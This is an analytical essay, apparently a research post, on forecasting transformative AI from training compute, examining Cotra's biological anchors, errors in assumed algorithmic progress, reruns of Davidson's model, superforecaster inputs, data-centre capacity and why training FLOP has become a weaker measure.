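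As developers pass through the range without success, the probability that the requirement lies above it grows, even with no new argument that the range is too low. If the probability of needing more than 1e33 starts at 10%, it rises to about 12% once they pass 1e28 and to 25% once they pass 1e31. The upper quartile is then at 1e33, the very top of the range.

The update is smaller if a run could use enough compute without visibly succeeding. Developers may train the wrong kind of model, or firms may need years to put a capable system to work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a 1e28 FLOP run would not visibly succeed even if the requirement were lower. Then about 4% of the probability stays below 1e28, and the quartiles are 2.6 OOM apart instead of 2.5. The gradual adjustment in Epoch AI's model similarly gives less weight to a run completed last year than to one completed several years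 ago.

Whether developers have passed 1e28 FLOP depends on which year's algorithms the range assumes. If it assumes 2025 algorithms, Grok 4's 5e26 physical FLOP is below the range. If it assumes 2020 algorithms and efficiency has tripled every year since, Grok 4 used about 1.2e29 effective FLOP, and a forecaster should already have removed the first two orders of magnitude from the range.

Forecasts that give only dates need the same treatment. Epoch AI's model gave a 10% probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2025, and it did not arrive. Removing that 10% and rescaling the rest puts the new median at the old 55th percentile. That percentile falls by 2030, so the median moves later by no more than about a year.

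### A bell-shaped distribution with the same quartiles

A log-uniform distribution treats 1e27 and 1e30 as equally plausible and anything just above 1e33 as impossible. A forecaster who finds the middle more likely might use a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the familiar bell curve. With quartiles at 3e28 and 3e31 FLOP, it is centred on 1e30 and has a standard deviation of 2.2 OOM. For any such curve, the width rule becomes

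width in years ≈ 1.35 × standard deviation in OOM ÷ g

By construction, the bell curve has the same 50% interval as the log-uniform distribution, 5.4 years at 3.6x a year. It puts 18% of its probability outside the range from 1e27 to 1e33, half on each side. Its 80% interval is 10.2 years, compared with 8.6 for the log-uniform distribution. The log-uniform distribution assigns about 9% to each year developers spend inside the range, while the bell curve assigns about 10% a year near the median and 4% near the ends of the range.

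The bell curve also puts about 7% of its probability below 5e26 FLOP, an amount developers had already used by mid-2025. Removing that part leaves quartiles 2.8 OOM apart. If developers then pass 1e28 FLOP without building transformative AI, the quartiles become about 2e29 and 7e31 FLOP, almost the same as with the log-uniform distribution.

So the shape of the distribution hardly affects a 50% interval when the quartiles are the same. It does matter for the probability of unlikely outcomes, such as transformative AI arriving within two years, and when the forecaster starts from the ends of the range rather than the quartiles. For example, treating 1e27 and 1e33 as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve puts the quartiles only 2.5 OOM apart.

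### Checking a published interval

Forecasters publish 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, so the percentage is the first thing to check. For a bell curve, the 80% interval is about 1.9 times as long as the 50% interval, and the 95% interval is about 2.9 times as long. Epoch AI's projection for Cotra's median requirement has a 95% interval of 2039 to 2060, which would correspond to a 50% interval of about seven years if it were symmetrical. Without this conversion, someone comparing it with another author's 50% interval might think it three times as uncertain as it is.

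If the author also gives compute quartiles, a reader can divide the OOM between them by the years between the date quartiles to get the average growth rate. For Cotra's forecast this is about 7 ÷ 56, or 0.13 OOM a year, so the compute available for a fixed requirement grows by only about a third annually. If the rate is far below current growth, the author must expect a slowdown, and the late end of the interval depends on when it starts. If it is above current growth, the author expects an acceleration or may have counted algorithmic progress twice.

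Several other details need checking in the text or the code:

- The requirement should have an algorithm year, and the supply of compute should use the same one.
- Growth rates and their limits should be distributions. If they are single values, the outer percentiles are probably too close together, even if the 50% interval looks reasonable.
- The probabilities may not add up to 100% by the last date shown. If they do, the author may have assumed that transformative AI arrives by then.
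- A forecast from several years ago may still include requirements that developers have since passed, or years that have since gone by.
- The date may refer to when the compute becomes affordable, when a developer finishes training, or when the economy has visibly changed. Waiting a fixed two years between these events moves the interval but doesn't widen it, while an uncertain wait does both.

These intervals don't account for the possibility that the method itself is wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* credits compute models with building on measurable quantities, but criticizes them for assuming the link between brain-equivalent compute and AGI rather than demonstrating it. A reader can allow for this by placing some probability above the range, for example a 20% chance that the requirement is far higher than the model permits or that compute alone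 will never be enough. The quartiles of the 1e27 to 1e33 range are then 3.75 OOM apart instead of 3, and at 3.6x growth a year the 50% interval widens from 5.4 to 6.7 years.

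## Did the dates go wrong because of the range or because of the growth rate?

Cotra's 2020 model put the median date for affordable transformative AI at about 2052. By early 2026, most forecasters who expected current methods to succeed gave dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander mostly blamed the growth rate for the error. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x.

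Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so we don't know whether Cotra's compute range or her date was wrong. Forecasters can check only how fast compute and algorithms have improved since 2020. The question is why her method gives a date about twenty years earlier with newer inputs.

### Comparing the inputs

Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compares the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. He thinks most of the criticism applies to Cotra too.

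| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Dividing the 3.6x by algorithmic progress gives the 2.8x. Both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of compute, but they ignored the growing length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training runs lengthened by about 1.4x a year, which is enough to explain the gap in the first row. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the total error.

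The 3.6x figure is only a rough summary of Cotra's forecast. She expected the physical compute of the largest training run to grow about fivefold a year until 2025, as companies caught up with what they could already afford. After that, her inputs for spending, prices and algorithms together give only about 2.5x a year. She forecast that the largest run of 2025 would use about 4e26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used an estimated 5e26. One reader on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, admitted having doubted that lenders would ever pay for data centres on the scale she assumed.

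Cotra's forecast of physical compute was accurate up to 2025. Her clear error so far is in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She also expected spending growth to slow sharply after 2025, but it is too early to say much about that.

### How one study produced the low figure

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition. They trained six leading models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the winning model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year.

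Cotra also had evidence that the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. Christiano told her that an older survey of six fields by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose halving times of two to three and a half years, longer than Hernandez and Brown had found, partly because nobody can yet optimise a transformative model directly. She also reasoned that such a model might need progress on several problems at once, such as vision and motor control.

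If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, her estimate would still have been well short of 3x a year. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and the rest comes from relying on the study. Alexander explains that measured progress can vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large savings.

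The same study contained evidence of faster progress. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that it found halving times of 25 days to six months on other tasks, mostly harder ones that used transformers. A six-month halving time means a gain of 4x a year, close to what Epoch AI later measured. But a 25-day one would mean about 25,000x a year, so a forecaster in 2020 had some reason to distrust these figures.

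Another reader suspected that the mistake mattered less than it seemed. If Cotra had started with a faster rate, she might have unconsciously adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. The reply was that she had little freedom to do this, because she knew of almost no other research on the question. The reader answered that in 2022 she had found about five reasons to move her dates earlier, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. The charge of unconscious bias is nearly impossible to test, as the reader partly admitted. Still, the 2022 update shows that there were other ways to reach an earlier date besides correcting the growth rate.

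### How many years does the growth rate explain?

GPT-3 used about 3e23 FLOP in 2020, and the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3e34. The difference is 11 orders of magnitude. With steady growth, the time needed to cover it is:

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute | Years from 2020 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.6x | 20 | 2040 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7x | 16 | 2036 |
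| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3x | 12 | 2032 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting the growth rate moves the arrival date about nine years earlier, and correcting only the algorithmic part moves it about eight. To get the same date at the old growth rate, Cotra would have needed to lower her median requirement by about five orders of magnitude, to 3e29 FLOP. That is a larger change than switching from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one, and it would have put her median at the level of the anchor she added in 2022, a brain-sized language model.

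This calculation supports Alexander, but it starts from 2040, while Cotra's model gave 2052. The 12-year difference comes from the slower growth she assumed after 2025 and from her ceilings on spending, prices and algorithms, which a higher growth rate doesn't remove. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms could cut the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most. If algorithms improve 3x a year, they reach that limit in 2026. After that, only more physical compute helps, and the training run needs 3e31 FLOP. If the largest run grows 3.6x a year from Grok 4, it reaches that size in early 2034.

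Keeping her limit therefore costs about three years. To get 2031, a forecaster has to reject the limit as well as the rate.

### The rerun also changed the requirement

Alexander adds that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. This doesn't show that the growth rate alone was to blame, because the rerun also changed the compute requirement. It raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5x a year, the rate in Davidson's interactive model, to about 12x, and lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

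| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The published date of 2030 is an average across scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035. In the rerun, the lower requirement alone moves the date by about eight years, and faster growth alone moves it by less than six. This suggests that both inputs matter, the requirement slightly more.

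The lower requirement rests on the rerun's guess that the AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. The rerun estimates that these systems had about 1e27 effective FLOP and finds that full automation needs a little over five orders of magnitude more.

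There was some evidence for a share of about this size. On METR's tests of research engineering, the best systems did about as well as human experts given four hours. But it takes a lot of judgement to get from test scores to a share of all research tasks. The rerun's conservative case assumes 1% automation and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of 1e35 FLOP.

The two changes are also connected. The rerun converts the physical compute of 2024 systems into 2022 terms by multiplying it by 3 for each year of algorithmic progress. If algorithms had improved 10x a year over those two and a half years, the same systems would have had about 20 times as much effective compute. This would have raised the estimated requirement by the same factor and cancelled part of the effect of faster growth.

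### The same anchors with a median near 2090

The superforecasters in the 2022 XPT tournament made errors that pushed the date the other way. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left the anchors and their weights alone:

| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
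| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Interpolating between the last two rows puts the superforecasters' median near 2090. Even their most aggressive answers gave only a 32% chance by 2050, and their most conservative gave 7%.

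The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, but their median was almost 40 years later than hers because they badly underestimated spending. At their price of 7e17 FLOP per dollar, $35 million buys about 2.5e25 FLOP, a twentieth of what Grok 4 used. Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress then makes slow spending delay arrival even more. At the superforecasters' rate, algorithms reach the medium-horizon limit after about 16 years, and physical compute grows by only 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. Physical compute would not reach the 3e31 FLOP still required until about 2081.

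Hadshar's comparison is better evidence than the rerun of Davidson's model because it changes only the growth inputs. Everyone used the same distribution for the compute requirement, but their different views about growth moved the median arrival date by decades. The comparison does not show whether that distribution was right.

### Single values and Moore's law

Hobbhahn had objected to Cotra's use of single values. By 2022 he had also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, although he had two more years of data than she did.

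A calculation that treats each anchor as a point at its median shows how much the single value for algorithmic progress matters. By 2032, growth of 3.6x a year from GPT-3 reaches only the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight. If algorithms improve 3x a year instead of 1.3x, growth also reaches the medium-horizon anchor, and the anchors within reach then have 65% of the weight. A forecaster who gave the faster rate a one-in-five chance would have put the probability for 2032 at 17% instead of 5%.

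Cotra's forecast looked cautious because its distribution for the compute requirement was extremely wide, but almost all of the uncertainty it included was about that one input. Alexander notes that she discussed which inputs mattered and gave readers a tool for changing them, yet the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that later became typical. He thinks a formal analysis with distributions for every input might have exposed the weak point.

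In a related criticism, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mostly a restatement of the assumption that Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computation, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford any requirement, however absurd. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it is still useful to calculate when the compute will arrive under this one.

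Moore's law matters more for later dates. Cotra expected prices to fall by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. That contributes only 0.7 of an order of magnitude between 2025 and 2031, so a forecast for the early 2030s barely depends on it. By the 2080s, spending and algorithms have reached their limits, so a forecast for that decade depends heavily on falling prices. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore stronger against the later half of Cotra's distribution than against her early dates.

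He also remarked in passing that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. His complaint that she had spent her time on the wrong inputs has held up better than his main criticism.

### Was the requirement wrong as well?

One critic of the retrospective thinks Alexander is too lenient on Cotra. The critic argues that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part of the problem and that she got it seriously wrong. A rough estimate with five inputs can work well if each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel and leave the result off by a factor of four or five. But the result could be wrong by any amount if even one input could be.

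The critic's main example is the evolution anchor, where nearly all the computation takes place in nematodes. The worms' nervous systems have little bearing on how humans became intelligent. (Alexander's retrospective gives this anchor as 1e45 FLOP and counts five anchors in all. Cotra's figure was 1e41, and Ahuja and Schmidt, who re-examined the anchor in 2023, correctly count six.)

Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them hardly changes the date. The critic compares this to an economist whose growth forecast gives 10% to the Second Coming and 10% to a visit from generous aliens. The extremes may balance, but the critic's point is that a government would still stop trusting the other 80% of the forecast. This is a fair reason to doubt the method, but it doesn't show whether the central estimate is too high or too low. Claiming that the estimated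 requirement was much too high means assuming that transformative AI will arrive soon with much less compute, which hasn't happened yet.

Existing models provide some evidence, though Alexander's reading of it is questionable. He rules out Cotra's anchor for horizons of seconds because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon length concerns feedback during training. If a model gets feedback within seconds and still learns to do hours of work, that is evidence for short horizons.

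Developers haven't fully tested the short-horizon anchor either. Even if algorithms improved 3x a year, its median is about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute. Developers now also train models on long problems with reinforcement learning, so current systems aren't a pure test of short horizons. But if the anchor turns out to be right, the requirement is 3.5 orders of magnitude below 3e34, and Cotra set her range too high as well as her growth rate too low.

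A related dispute concerns models that reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky had argued that developers would find other ways to turn compute into intelligence, and in a comment on Astral Codex Ten he says these models are exactly the sort of thing he meant. They are still deep learning, but he thinks the change was large enough to invalidate Cotra's calculation. The critic agrees, and adds that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

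Alexander thinks the effect was too small to explain a twenty-year error. Another defender of the anchors argues that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't use it to replace many orders of magnitude of training. Davidson had estimated that extra running compute might reduce the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude. At a growth rate of 10.7x a year, that would bring the arrival date forward by one to three years, much less than the nine years that the growth rate explains.

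### An algorithm year with little behind it

Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons between artificial devices and natural ones, such as dialysis machines and kidneys. Schneider-Joseph objects that these comparisons provide little information about machine learning in 2020, so Cotra could have made nearly the same estimate in 2000 or 2040.

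If so, the label "2020 algorithms" is partly arbitrary. Placing the estimate five years too early or too late changes the requirement by only 0.6 orders of magnitude if algorithms improve 1.3x a year, but by 2.4 if they improve 3x a year. The growth rate Alexander considers correct therefore makes the requirement less reliable than it seemed in 2020.

Someone replying on the blog pointed out that Cotra had also compared the models of her day with animals by brain size. That comparison does depend on the year, because models improve. But it was only a rough check, since nobody has a good way to compare a language model's intelligence with a bee's.

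### How fast do algorithms really improve?

Blaming the growth rate also requires a reliable estimate of it. Epoch AI's usual figure is 3x a year, but it has also given a central estimate of 6x, with a range from 1x to 50x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, puts "catch-up" progress at 16x to 60x a year. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match what an existing model can do. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks 3x is too low for catch-up progress and 16x to 26x is too high.

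Progress towards matching an existing model is probably faster than progress towards a model nobody has built. A developer who is catching up knows the goal is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the leading model's answers. Cotra made a similar point about ImageNet in 2020, arguing that researchers improve fastest on goals they can measure. Her low estimate was wrong, but the difference between the two kinds of progress is still a reason not to apply MIRI's figure to transformative AI.

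Other evidence suggests that many well-known improvements are small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues in which five common changes to language models, including a better tokenizer and a different activation function, together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. The post's guess is that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might save another factor of three, and that tricks the study left out might save a further factor of two. Multiplied together, these savings come to a factor of about nine. Progress of 3x a year would produce that in two years, so most of the measured gain must come from other sources.

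Some efficiency gains may appear only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million, on more powerful chips. The changes that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. If that is common, gains measured on small models understate how much the compute needed to train a very large model has fallen, and no single yearly multiplier is right for every size.

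The table shows what each rate would imply. It starts with Grok 4's 5e26 physical FLOP in mid-2025, applies five years of algorithmic progress, and then lets physical compute grow 3.6x a year:

| Algorithmic progress a year | Grok 4's effective FLOP, 2020 base | Largest run reaches 3e34 effective FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1x (none) | 5e26 | 2039 |
| 1.3x | 2e27 | 2036 |
| 3x | 1.2e29 | late 2030 |
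| 6x | 4e30 | mid-2028 |
| 16x | 5e32 | mid-2026 |
| 60x | 4e35 | already passed |

Alexander's explanation works well if the true rate of algorithmic progress is between about 3x and 6x. If the rate is 1x, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, Cotra was too optimistic about algorithms, and anyone who expects transformative AI around 2030 would have to justify that date with a much lower compute requirement.

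At growth rates of 16x or more, developers would already have had enough effective compute to reach Cotra's median, yet transformative AI has not arrived. Either such rates don't hold for the most advanced models, or the requirement with 2020 algorithms is probably above 3e34. If the requirement is higher, Cotra underestimated both it and the growth rate, and the two errors would partly cancel.

Even at 3x, faster growth alone does not justify the earliest current forecasts. The largest run would reach about 1.5e32 effective FLOP by mid-2028, so someone who expects transformative AI by then has to believe the requirement is at least two orders of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon median.

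## How far into the range has training gone, and what do forecasters use now?

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5e26 FLOP, which is half the low end of the 1e27 to 1e33 range. xAI released the model in mid-2025, and Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known in September 2026. Newer models have probably used more, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the training compute of their leading models, and only informal guesses exist for the closed frontier models of 2026.

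Even the published figures are approximate. Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. For Grok 4, a calculation from the hardware gives a similar number. At the launch, xAI indicated that Grok 4's pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, took as much compute as Grok 3's, which ran on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip can perform 1e15 FLOP/s and xAI got 40% of that for three months, pretraining took about 3e26 FLOP. One commentator who tracks AI hardware adds about 9e25 for the reinforcement learning that followed, for a total of about 4e26.

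The same commentator guesses 1.3e27 FLOP for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. He again assumes three months of training at 40% of the cluster's top speed, on a cluster equal to about 200,000 H100s. This time he also assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Anthropic has not confirmed the estimate or the assumptions behind it. If he is right, physical compute has only just entered the range.

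### What the largest data centres could train

Data centers are easier to observe than training runs. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and reports it in H100 equivalents. The largest in 2026 is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The table assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed. The longest training run that makes economic sense is about nine months.

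| Site | Expected or actual date | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) | Nine-month run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 million | 7.5e27 | 2e28 |
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 1.4e28 | 4e28 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.5e28 | 7e28 |

The record for a single site has grown about 3.3x a year since August 2024, close to the 3.6x growth rate used in the earlier examples. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several big projects should bring the record back to trend. In 2022, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use about 5e28 FLOP. Hyperion could complete a run of that size in about six months, starting in 2028.

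Developers are unlikely to give a whole site to one run. Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use Colossus 2, for example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, spread over many sites. In 2025, about half of its compute went to serving customers and half to research and training. Experiments probably took more of the second half than final training runs did, as they had in 2024. The table therefore gives upper limits for single sites. A developer could exceed them by linking several sites, but companies have so far done this only at smaller scales.

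The hardware commentator expects the largest pretraining runs to reach about 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031. By 2031, growth in physical compute alone would have covered a little over two of the six orders of magnitude between 1e27 and 1e33.

### Which anchors have developers passed?

Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so the comparison depends on how much algorithms have improved since then. The next table converts three runs into 2020 terms, applying five years of algorithmic progress to Grok 4 and six to the others.

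| Algorithmic progress | Grok 4, 5e26 FLOP | Guess for Mythos 5, 1.3e27 FLOP | 100 days on Colossus 2, 7.5e27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 2e27 | 7e27 | 4e28 |
| 3x a year | 1.2e29 | 9e29 | 5.5e30 |
| 6x a year | 4e30 | 6e31 | 3.5e32 |

At the slowest rate, neither Grok 4 nor Mythos 5 has reached the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP. At 3x a year, Grok 4 exceeds that median by a factor of 12 but is a factor of 80 below the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP, which a 100-day run on Colossus 2 would almost reach. At 6x a year, Grok 4 is within a factor of three of the short-horizon median, and the guess for Mythos 5 is above it.

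Algorithms are a far larger source of uncertainty than the training runs. For Grok 4, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 2,000.

A training run can also pass an anchor in effective compute without producing the model that the anchor describes. Cotra's short-horizon model has about 3e14 parameters. The commentator's guess for Mythos 5 implies about 1.3e12 active parameters (those used to process each token), over 200 times fewer. Converting to effective compute assumes that better algorithms make up for the whole difference. They may do so for the tasks researchers use to measure efficiency, but not for the abilities that Cotra thought would require a brain-sized model.

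### What the missing transformation implies

By Cotra's economic definition, transformative AI has not arrived, since the world economy is nowhere near doubling every two and a half years. So far, AI has affected the economy mainly through construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that spending on computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026. One AI researcher wrote that year that he saw no large, widespread effects on employment. A reader replied that his small business had already replaced several designers, translators and customer support workers with AI. They were contractors, so he doubted official job figures would show the loss.

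It is harder to say how close AI is to the lower bar Cotra adopted in 2022, automating most of the work in AI research and engineering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and says the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including GPT-6 Astra's successor GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when it tested them on its own work in November 2026. This evidence is relevant because Epoch AI does research about AI. But Epoch AI is one small organisation that does not train frontier models, and a model could fall short there and still speed up engineering at a large AI company.

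Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test that bears more directly on Cotra's original reasoning. The test uses a complex board game to find out whether models improve with experience, and the results suggest that they struggle to. Cotra gave long horizons substantial weight because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar things quickly. Current models have become very capable without obviously acquiring that ability, as she would have expected if short-horizon training produces useful models but not fast learners.

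The fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived is evidence against low compute requirements, but the strength of that evidence depends on the row of the table. At 3x a year, it counts mainly against the lifetime anchor, which had only 5% of the weight. At 6x, it also starts to count against the short-horizon anchor, and the two together had 25%. Neither anchor should be dropped entirely, because each is a broad distribution with much of its probability above the median, and a developer can have enough compute without yet knowing how to use it. Treating each anchor as a point and dropping both would raise the lower quartile of what remained from 1e31 to 3e34 FLOP, which is too large a change for this evidence to support.

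The lifetime anchor may also be becoming more relevant. One commentator puts a human lifetime's computation at 3e23 FLOP, somewhat below Cotra's 1e24, and estimates that buying this much cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 by 2030. Many research groups will then be able to run experiments at that scale and try designs quite unlike language models. On this view, we would learn more from thousands of cheap failures than from one large run that passes the lifetime anchor without success. Even if progress in language models stalled, he would give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade. When a reader asked why the requirement should be close to a lifetime's computation rather than evolution's, he answered that forecasters should give some weight to both, but less to evolution because it was so inefficient.

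### Why training compute has become a weaker measure

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue OpenAI's pattern of 100-fold increases. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length before answering, which let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

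In Epoch AI's example, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pretraining, with post-training unchanged. The total falls by a factor of nine, the same reduction as two years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year. Epoch AI warns that the saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead of a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and that a larger model would have made all three harder to manage. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at programming, so waiting would have hurt OpenAI.

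The saving is partly a one-off. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. Further increases would then raise total training compute almost as much as increases in pretraining do. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not released the figures needed to check this.

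Meanwhile, the largest training run stopped being a good guide to the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year, the trend for the largest runs, would have meant about 56 times. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models.

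Reinforcement learning also makes FLOP harder to interpret. During pretraining, a chip can process many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write out its attempts one token after another, and the chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. The hardware commentator estimates that chips perform only about 12% of the operations they could during reinforcement learning, compared with 40% in pretraining. If a developer divides chip time equally between the two stages, reinforcement learning will account for less than a quarter of the total FLOP, so the count understates what that stage cost and perhaps how much it contributed.

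Compute totals also depend on other choices about what to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one. Counting only the final run also leaves out experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent more on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since its yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Precision is also ignored, since an 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, the same as a more precise 16-bit operation.

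Finally, training compute leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 1e12 active parameters uses 2e15 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 2e18 to write a million. The longer answer may solve a problem the shorter one could not, yet the model's training compute is the same. This form of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6x in the year to late 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6x.

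### Time horizon, uplift and revenue

METR's time horizon avoids most of these problems because it measures the length of the tasks a system can finish. A longer horizon may come from more pretraining, better reinforcement learning or more thinking time, and forecasters don't have to add these up in one unit.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, uses time horizon along with coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is how much faster programmers work with AI than without it. It is the closest of the three to Cotra's 2022 target, but measuring it requires estimating how fast the same people would have worked without AI. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, including abilities that no benchmark covers. It also depends on prices, competition and chip supply, so it can rise even if the models don't improve.

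Forecasters often have to estimate one measure from another. In 2026, one researcher tried to predict the time horizon, at 80% success, of Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had published a capabilities index only as a chart, so he measured the distances between points in pixels and calculated that the model was 8.4 points above its predecessor, Opus 4.6. He first predicted about 2.5 hours, based on the earlier relationship between the index and the time horizon. He raised this to 3.5 hours after noticing that one of his two reference models was above the trend and the other below it. The choice of reference models therefore changed the estimate by 40%, which is modest compared with the uncertainty in the anchors, but this was an estimate for a model that already existed.

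### Can task length be tied to compute?

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* tried to tie the time horizon back to training compute. It fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to METR's task lengths at 50% success and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The slope was 0.694, so ten times as much compute went with tasks about five times as long. If training compute grows 5x a year, that slope implies that task length doubles roughly every seven months.

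The author then extrapolated to much longer tasks:

| Task length at 50% success | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5 months | 1e31 |
| 100 years | 1e35 |
| 5,000 years | 1e37 |

He called AI at the 100-year level weak superintelligence and concluded that it was a very long time away without a breakthrough in software or hardware. He considered 1e31 FLOP about the most anyone could manage, and pictured 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units running for a year at 90% of their top speed. To reach that total, each unit has to be as fast as about 350 H100s, so it must be a whole rack of chips. Together, the units would have over eight times the capacity of all AI chips sold through 2025 combined.

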